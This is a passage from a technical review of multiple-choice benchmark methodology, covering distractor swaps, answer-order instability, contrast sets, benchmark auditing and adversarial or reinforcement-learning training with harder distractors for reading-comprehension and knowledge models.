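A model gets some items right because the old distractors happened to suit it, so some answers would flip from right to wrong with any new distractors. The experimenter can count these flips by making a second swap that replaces the old distractors with new ones of the same ordinary kind. Only flips beyond that number are evidence about the cue.

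McNemar's paired test checks whether the drop could be due to chance, using only the 12 items whose result changed. If the swap had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur with probability 0.039. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of 100 items would give a probability of about 0.19 and miss the effect. The paired test requires the result for each item, which is one reason to publish individual answers along with the accuracy.

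The experimenter can next check which wrong options the model chose. If one of three distractors was replaced and the model made its errors at random, about a third of them would be on the new option. A much larger share means the new option attracts the model. This measure is mainly useful when a language model sees all the options together. If the model scores each option separately, every item it newly gets wrong is lost to a new option anyway. And if all three distractors are new, every error is on a new option regardless of the cause. In that case, the experimenter can use one distractor of each kind and compare how often the model chooses each, as in STARC.

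Models' errors follow patterns. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports that recording which option a model chose gives about twice as much information about its ability as recording only whether it was right. The study found a gain on every benchmark it included.

The wrong options that readers choose can also distinguish readers with similar scores. When Berzak and colleagues hid the passage, people chose the option with no support in the passage 27.5% of the time, and RoBERTa chose it 23.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that people relied more on general knowledge, which makes such options plausible.

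A score below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop, because a model that was guessing would score near chance. When one of the options was "A, B and C", five of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested scored below 25%.

Even a below-chance score doesn't rule out a trick question or a wrong answer key, since either can push people below chance too. With the magnet options, people scored 94%, which makes both explanations unlikely.

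### Keeping options in the same position

All these measures assume that nothing changed except the distractors. Reshuffling the options breaks that assumption and produces flips of its own.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested whether models' answers stay the same when the options are reordered. They rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 ARC questions so that each option appeared once in every position. An answer counted as stable only if the model chose the same option in every rotation, regardless of its letter. They set the models to give their most probable output, so random sampling does not explain changes in the answers.

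| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Unstable answers on MMLU | Unstable answers on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 30.0% |

These percentages cover all the rotations, so a single reshuffle would change fewer answers. None of the four is among the strongest current models, which may change their answers less often. But even 6% is as large as some of the effects researchers have attributed to new distractors.

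Averaging over several option orders corrects the overall score but not the individual answers. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, its accuracy was almost the same wherever the correct option appeared, but 53.3% of its answers still changed with the order. An experimenter who wants to count flips should therefore give each new distractor the same letter as the one it replaces. To check that the result doesn't depend on one order, they can rotate the options in the same way in the original and altered questions, then compare the two versions in each order.

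Moving options can also change which questions have their key at each letter. Hanna and Feng found 41 questions whose key referred to other options, such as "all of the above", and in 37 of them the key was option D. A model's accuracy on questions with the key at D therefore depends partly on how it handles such options. When GPT-4.1 mini rated each option separately, excluding these questions raised its accuracy where the key was D from 77.4% to 82.6%.

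### Contrast sets

An options-only test doesn't show whether a model uses the same cues when it sees the whole item. One study suggests that these cues matter less than they might seem to.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a contrast set, a collection of paired items in which a small change reverses the right answer. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different correct answers. For example, the options "the sun" and "the rain" could go with "What dries the washing?" and "What fills the puddles?" A model that ignores the question therefore can't score above 50%.

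They started with 7,611 questions from six science and common-sense datasets on which models do well from the options alone. They linked two questions if the correct answer to each meant the same as a distractor of the other, so "rain" could match "rainfall". Both options are therefore likely to be plausible for both questions. An algorithm then chose the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice, which gave a contrast set of 820 questions in 410 pairs. Three doctoral students compared 50 of these questions with randomly paired ones and found the contrast set's distractors significantly more plausible.

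The researchers tested 12 language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, on the original questions and on the contrast set. If one model had relied on the options much more than the others, it should have fallen in the ranking, but the rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, only four pairs changed order with five examples and three with ten.

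Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models don't rely on options-only shortcuts when they can see the question. The rankings support only the narrower conclusion that no model relied on these shortcuts much more than the others. If shortcuts had raised all 12 models' scores by 15 points, all 12 would have lost those points on the contrast set and their ranking would not have changed. Higher-ranked models also tended to do better from the options alone, so removing the shortcut could narrow the gaps between models without changing their order.

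It is hard to tell from accuracy whether a model relies on shortcuts, because the original questions had two to eight options and the contrast set has two. A better measure would be the share of pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly. That share is zero for a model that ignores the question and 25% for one that guesses at random each time.

The study also used questions without passages. A contrast set for reading would keep the question and options and change the passage. Mara would miss her connection in Gothenburg in one version and in Malmö in the other. A model that got both right could not have relied on the question and options alone, though it might still have picked whichever city the passage mentioned. To prevent that, both passages would have to mention both cities.

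### Rejecting a distractor by itself

A model can choose the right option and still accept a wrong one. In the exam experiments by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning scored 87.1% on GRE reading, compared with 70.2% for the five students, but it was worse at rejecting distractors that came with a rationale. The researchers conclude that answering questions and rejecting distractors are largely independent skills.

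This is consistent with the contrast set, because a model that picks the least wrong option, as Wang and colleagues propose, can still find that option by using the question and the passage properly. Swapping in a more convincing distractor could make such a model answer incorrectly even if it had never used a shortcut.

The rejection test has another weakness besides the persuasive rationale. Every option the models judged was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would score perfectly. Showing the key with a rationale in half the trials would separate good judgment from a general tendency to say yes or no. An ordinary option swap avoids both problems, because nobody argues for the distractor and the key is always available.

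### Looking for faults with deliberately easy distractors

Test makers can also find broken items by swapping wrong options. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced all the wrong options in 4,000 items from four tests with city names. This should make almost any question easy, so an item that models still get wrong is worth checking for faults. Average accuracy for three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rose from 60.2% to 98.6% on MMLU and from 91.4% to 99.7% on ARC.

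The rise shows that the original distractors caused most of the errors. It is weak evidence of understanding, because the correct answer was usually the only option that wasn't a city, so a model could have found it without reading the question.

People reviewed the 30 items that the models still got wrong after this swap. The swap was designed to be harmless, but it had broken 21 of them. Fifteen of these had a negative condition, such as asking which option is not a mammal, so any city was a correct answer. In the other six, a city happened to be a plausible answer, mostly because the question was about a place. The remaining nine items had possible faults of their own, such as a wrong answer key or a fraction that a computer had converted into a date.

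Song and Park also looked at the probabilities that the models gave to the original options. They recorded the probability of the chosen option and how evenly the rest was spread over the others. The measure of evenness is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂(n − 1)

where n is the number of options and pᵢ is an unchosen option's share of the remaining probability. Suppose a model gives Gothenburg 70%. If the other three cities get 10% each, H is 1. If Malmö gets 28% and the other two 1% each, H is about 0.27, because Malmö is the only serious rival.

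In a swap experiment, these probabilities could show that a new distractor competed strongly with the chosen answer, even if no answers changed. But they can't be used to judge whether an individual item is faulty, because the three models' values of H for the same item were almost uncorrelated. The researchers therefore use H only to describe whole tests.

Their search for faults also misses most of them. Experts had already checked 373 of the MMLU items and found nine flawed. Replacing the distractors with city names exposed two of the nine, with no false alarms. Adding a language model that judged the clarity of each item raised this to four, but also flagged seven sound items. A low detection rate is expected, because replacing every distractor removes any second right answer among them. The method can find a wrong key but not a second right answer, which is the fault an option swap is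 most likely to introduce.

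## Training models on swapped options

A cue such as word overlap misleads a model because it was a good predictor of the right answer in training. Adversarial training tries to fix this by adding altered items to the training set, so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. This may make the model read more carefully, but the model may also learn to recognise the new distractors, which would raise its score on the swapped test without improving its reading.

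### RoBERTa on AdvRACE

Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on AdvRACE's four kinds of altered item: extracted distractors, model-written distractors, misleading sentences in the passage, and misspellings that swap two neighbouring letters of an important word.

For each kind, they altered a random quarter of the RACE training items and added the altered versions to the original training set, so one item in five was altered. They trained another version of RoBERTa on all four kinds at once, which doubled the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a column for each kind of added item.

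| Test | None | Extracted distractors | Model-written distractors | Misleading sentences | Misspellings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Extracted distractors | 48.8 | 89.4 | 60.3 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 89.9 |
| Model-written distractors | 68.9 | 73.3 | 86.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 87.8 |
| Misleading sentences | 62.3 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 | 57.8 | 88.0 |
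| Misspellings | 69.4 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 75.4 |

Training on extracted distractors raised accuracy on them from 48.8% to 89.4%, which is 9.4 points above the same model's score on the original test. That lead is a warning sign because the two tests have the same passages, questions and correct answers, and people did slightly worse with the extracted distractors. Better reading should help on both tests, so it doesn't explain why the model scored higher on the one with more tempting distractors. Si and colleagues suspected overfitting.

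The options-only scores support the same conclusion. With model-written distractors, RoBERTa's accuracy was only 2.8 points higher when it had the passage and question as well as the options than when it had the options alone, compared with 43.9 points higher on the original items.

Misspellings are a useful contrast because they don't mark any option as wrong. They are also the only alteration on which the trained models stayed below their scores on the original test.

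Training on one kind of swapped option also improved accuracy somewhat on the other. Training on extracted distractors raised RoBERTa's accuracy on model-written ones from 68.9% to 73.3%, recovering 4.4 of the 14.8 points it had lost. Training on model-written distractors recovered 11.5 of the 34.9 points lost on extracted ones. Si and colleagues attribute this to the similar format of the two swaps. Both kinds of distractor are machine-made, so a model that had learned to recognise machine-made options would gain on both.

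That can't explain why training on extracted distractors also raised accuracy on misleading sentences from 62.3% to 76.2%, because teachers wrote all the options in that test. Si and colleagues suggest that the model relied less on matching text, which would be a real improvement. But it may have gone further and learned to reject any option whose words occur in the passage, since every extracted distractor was copied from the passage and wrong. Such a rule would help when a distractor is inserted into the passage, but hurt when the correct answer repeats the passage's wording. That might be why this training lowered RoBERTa's accuracy the most on the original test.

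### A diagnostic for the learned rule

Si and colleagues checked what RoBERTa had learned from the misleading sentences. To make each one, they changed one or more words in the question to change its meaning, added one of the distractors, and inserted the result at a random point in the passage. They did this twice per item. For the question "Where did Mara miss her connection?", an inserted text might be "Where did Mara catch her connection? Malmö".

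The diagnostic test inserts the unchanged question and its correct answer, such as "Where did Mara miss her connection? Gothenburg". This gives the answer away, so the item should be easier than the original.

| Added training items | Misleading sentences | Question and correct answer inserted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 95.8% |
| Misleading sentences | 88.0% | 19.7% |
| All four kinds | 88.0% | 11.3% |

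The trained model scored about 82% on the original test but only 19.7% on the diagnostic. It should have scored about 82% on the diagnostic too if it had learned to ignore the inserted text, and about 25% if the text had merely confused it. The lower score means it was rejecting the correct option. The rule it learned must be close to "find the text that resembles the question, and reject the option that goes with it". That rule never ruled out the correct option in training, because such text always came with a wrong one.

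The ordinary model's 95.8% isn't good evidence of reading either, because a model that only matches words would do just as well. Word matching probably also explains its 62.3% on the misleading sentences. Training seems to have reversed the word matching instead of replacing it with a comparison of the two questions' meanings.

A similar diagnostic would work for models trained on extracted distractors. Its items would have a correct answer copied from the passage and distractors that don't appear in it. If the trained model did much worse on these items than the ordinary model, it would have learned to avoid copied phrases.

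### Adding a magnet option to each question

Lin and colleagues tried a different form of training against magnet options. They added a fifth option to each RACE training question, chosen at random from the 400 options with the highest interference scores. They trained the smaller version of each model this way. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the change in training.

| Test | BERT-base | ALBERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
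|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 → 60.1 | 68.3 → 68.9 | 73.8 → 72.3 |
| "A, B and C" replaces a distractor | 9.4 → 57.6 | 21.7 → 68.1 | 16.6 → 72.5 |
| The sentence about the film replaces a distractor | 38.1 → 67.0 | 33.4 → 74.0 | 65.6 → 77.8 |

After training, RoBERTa-base scored 77.8% with the sentence about the film, 5.5 points above its score on the original test. The higher score is less suspicious than on AdvRACE because the swap replaces a real distractor with an easy one. RoBERTa-base got 27.7% of the original items wrong. If it chose the removed distractor in a third of those errors, it could gain up to 9.2 points by always rejecting the new option.

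RoBERTa-base gained almost nothing when "A, B and C" replaced a distractor. If both swaps removed the same distractors, the model must still have ranked "A, B and C" above the correct answer on at least 5.3% of the items, because the two scores would have been equal if it had always rejected the new options.

The models could have memorised the 400 options, because each one appeared as a wrong answer roughly 220 times in every pass through RACE's training set of about 88,000 questions. The two options in the table were probably among the 400. But interference also fell for the next 600 options in the ranking, which the researchers had not used in training. In a further test on 1,186 randomly chosen options, training with high-interference options reduced the bias more than training with low-interference ones. Memorising individual options can't explain these results, but learning a type of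 phrase can explain part of them, because a model that has learned to reject "all the above" will probably reject "Both B and C" too.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Lin and colleagues conclude that their training greatly reduces the models' biases, whereas Si and colleagues conclude that adversarial training isn't a reliable defence. Both groups used RACE and models that score each option separately, but they added different kinds of distractor and looked for different side effects of training.

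Magnet options come from RACE itself, so people wrote them, as they wrote the correct answers, and a model can't reject them by recognising machine-made text. It can reject them for being unrelated to the passage, which is a sound reason on any reading test. Rules that would work on AdvRACE's swapped items, such as rejecting copied phrases, fail when the correct answer contains a copied phrase.

The format also matters. Lin and colleagues kept the teachers' distractors in every question, so a model that rejected the magnet option still had to solve the original problem. On AdvRACE's swapped items, however, a model that recognises machine-made options can find the correct answer by elimination.

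The favourable result would be more convincing with a test like the AdvRACE diagnostic. The new training items taught the models that options such as "All of the above" are almost always wrong, but in exams they are sometimes right. Accuracy on the original test barely changed, but if such options are the correct answer to only a few of its questions, the average would hide a large drop on those questions. Measuring accuracy on them alone would show whether the models had learned to judge such options or had just replaced a bias towards them with a bias against them.

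### Planted hints and varied distractors

Parikh and colleagues report an extreme case of models learning a cue from altered items. They added a sentence to the start of each passage saying that the answer was at the end, and then added the question and its correct answer to the end. Five networks trained on ordinary RACE items hardly used this hint. The Gated Attention Reader, for instance, scored 44.5% with it and 44.1% without. After training on items with hints, the five networks scored between 95.1% and 98.9% on such items, but only 27.0% to 29.5% on ordinary RACE items, which is close to chance.

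The training only required the networks to find the hint, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than Parikh and colleagues' conclusion that the networks can only learn patterns and don't understand language. It does show why adversarial training should keep the original items. When Si and colleagues kept them, RoBERTa lost at most 3.7 points on the original test, but it still learned a second rule for the altered items.

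Another safeguard is to vary the altered items. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, studied the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang had added to Wikipedia paragraphs. In those training items, the misleading sentence always came last, and its false answer came from a fixed list that used "Chicago" for any place. A model could therefore learn to ignore the last sentence or the word "Chicago".

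Wang and Bansal put the sentence at a random point. For each false answer, they used a correct answer of the same type from another question. Altered items made up 20% of the training data with either method. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training | Original test | Sentence at the end | Sentence at the start, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| With fixed alterations | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
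| With varied alterations | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

A model trained with fixed alterations was almost as easy to mislead as before when the sentence moved and the false answers changed. Training with varied alterations removed that weakness. Varying the position mattered more than varying the false answers, since a model trained with random positions but fixed false answers still scored 73.7 on the last test.

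Variety may not be enough, though. AdvRACE's misleading sentences also appeared at random points and used many different wrong answers, but they were always false, and RoBERTa still learned to reject any answer that came with a question-like sentence. Removing that cue would require some of the inserted sentences to be true. Similarly, for option swaps, each kind of replacement would have to be the correct answer in some training items.

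### Training newer language models

The closest experiments with newer language models use questions about general knowledge, medicine or video. In one of them, Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions in their original form and in two versions with the option "None of the above", which was the correct answer in one version and a wrong one in the other. The table compares this model with one trained only on questions without that option.

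| MMLU test | Trained without "None of the above" | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" replaces the key | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" replaces a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% |

These figures are for training on pairs of right and wrong responses, which worked better than imitating right responses alone. The model gained 29.2 points when "None of the above" was right and lost 9.4 when it was wrong, so part of the gain came from choosing that option more often. The same happened on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training. The proportions in the training set may have caused this. If the two altered versions were equally common, "None of the above" was right half the time it appeared, compared with a quarter for an ordinary option. Using three distractor versions for every key version would remove that advantage.

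A model trained on hard distractors can still learn a shortcut, even when the questions have been filtered. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about short clips whose options differed only in the action, such as moving an object left or right. They had removed every question the model answered correctly three times in a row without the video. Training raised accuracy from 49.1% to 89.6% with the video, but also from 19.3% to 49.8% without it. On a differently written test, training left accuracy with the video at 61.1% but raised accuracy without it from 21.3% to 38.3%.

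The last increase is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. The filter also removed test items that the untrained model could guess, which pushed its score without the video below chance. The second test has three options per question, so a model that guessed differently would score about 33% without having learned a shortcut.

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each right answer, so an easy distractor can reward bad reasoning. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, express the problem as

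P(right answer | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, n is the number of options, and s is how strongly the model favours the key despite its flawed reasoning. With four options and λ = 0.5, a weak set of distractors with s = 0.8 would reward flawed reasoning 52.5% of the time. A stronger set with s = 0.3 would reward it 27.5% of the time.

They tested this by training two models on MMLU-Pro questions cut down to the correct answer and one wrong option. They measured a wrong option's strength for each model as the share of that model's wrong answers that went to it. They then tested the models on questions with ten options.

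| Distractor used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Training on weak distractors hurt the models much more than training on the strongest ones helped. The models trained on weak distractors soon answered most training questions correctly and wrote shorter reasoning.

Guo and colleagues had a language model improve the wrong options in a medical exam over seven rounds, replacing the weakest whenever a new one attracted more wrong answers. Training on the improved options instead of the originals raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a sample of 200 responses, the share that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning fell from 26% to 11%.

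These gains are much smaller than those on AdvRACE, but they are better evidence of improvement. The test questions kept their own distractors, so recognising the new training distractors would not have raised scores. The method also needed a check for second right answers, because training on a question with two right answers would penalise a model for choosing one of them. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the language model generated at least one distractor that meant the same as the key, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1".

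Removing the options from a test prevents models from answering by spotting the wrong ones. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) removed important reasoning steps from texts and had GPT-5 write wrong alternatives in a similar style and length. With three options, a 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly solved the mathematics items by finding flaws in the wrong ones. With nine, it got over 70% of the items right on some attempts and wrong on others, and such items are the most useful for reinforcement learning.

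Adding over 700,000 of these items to the model's training raised its scores by 2.7 points in mathematics and 3.5 in science, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 for more training on the old data. Most of the tests were not multiple-choice, so the model must have learned something besides how to reject GPT-5's distractors. But the new items also covered new subject matter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the harder options.
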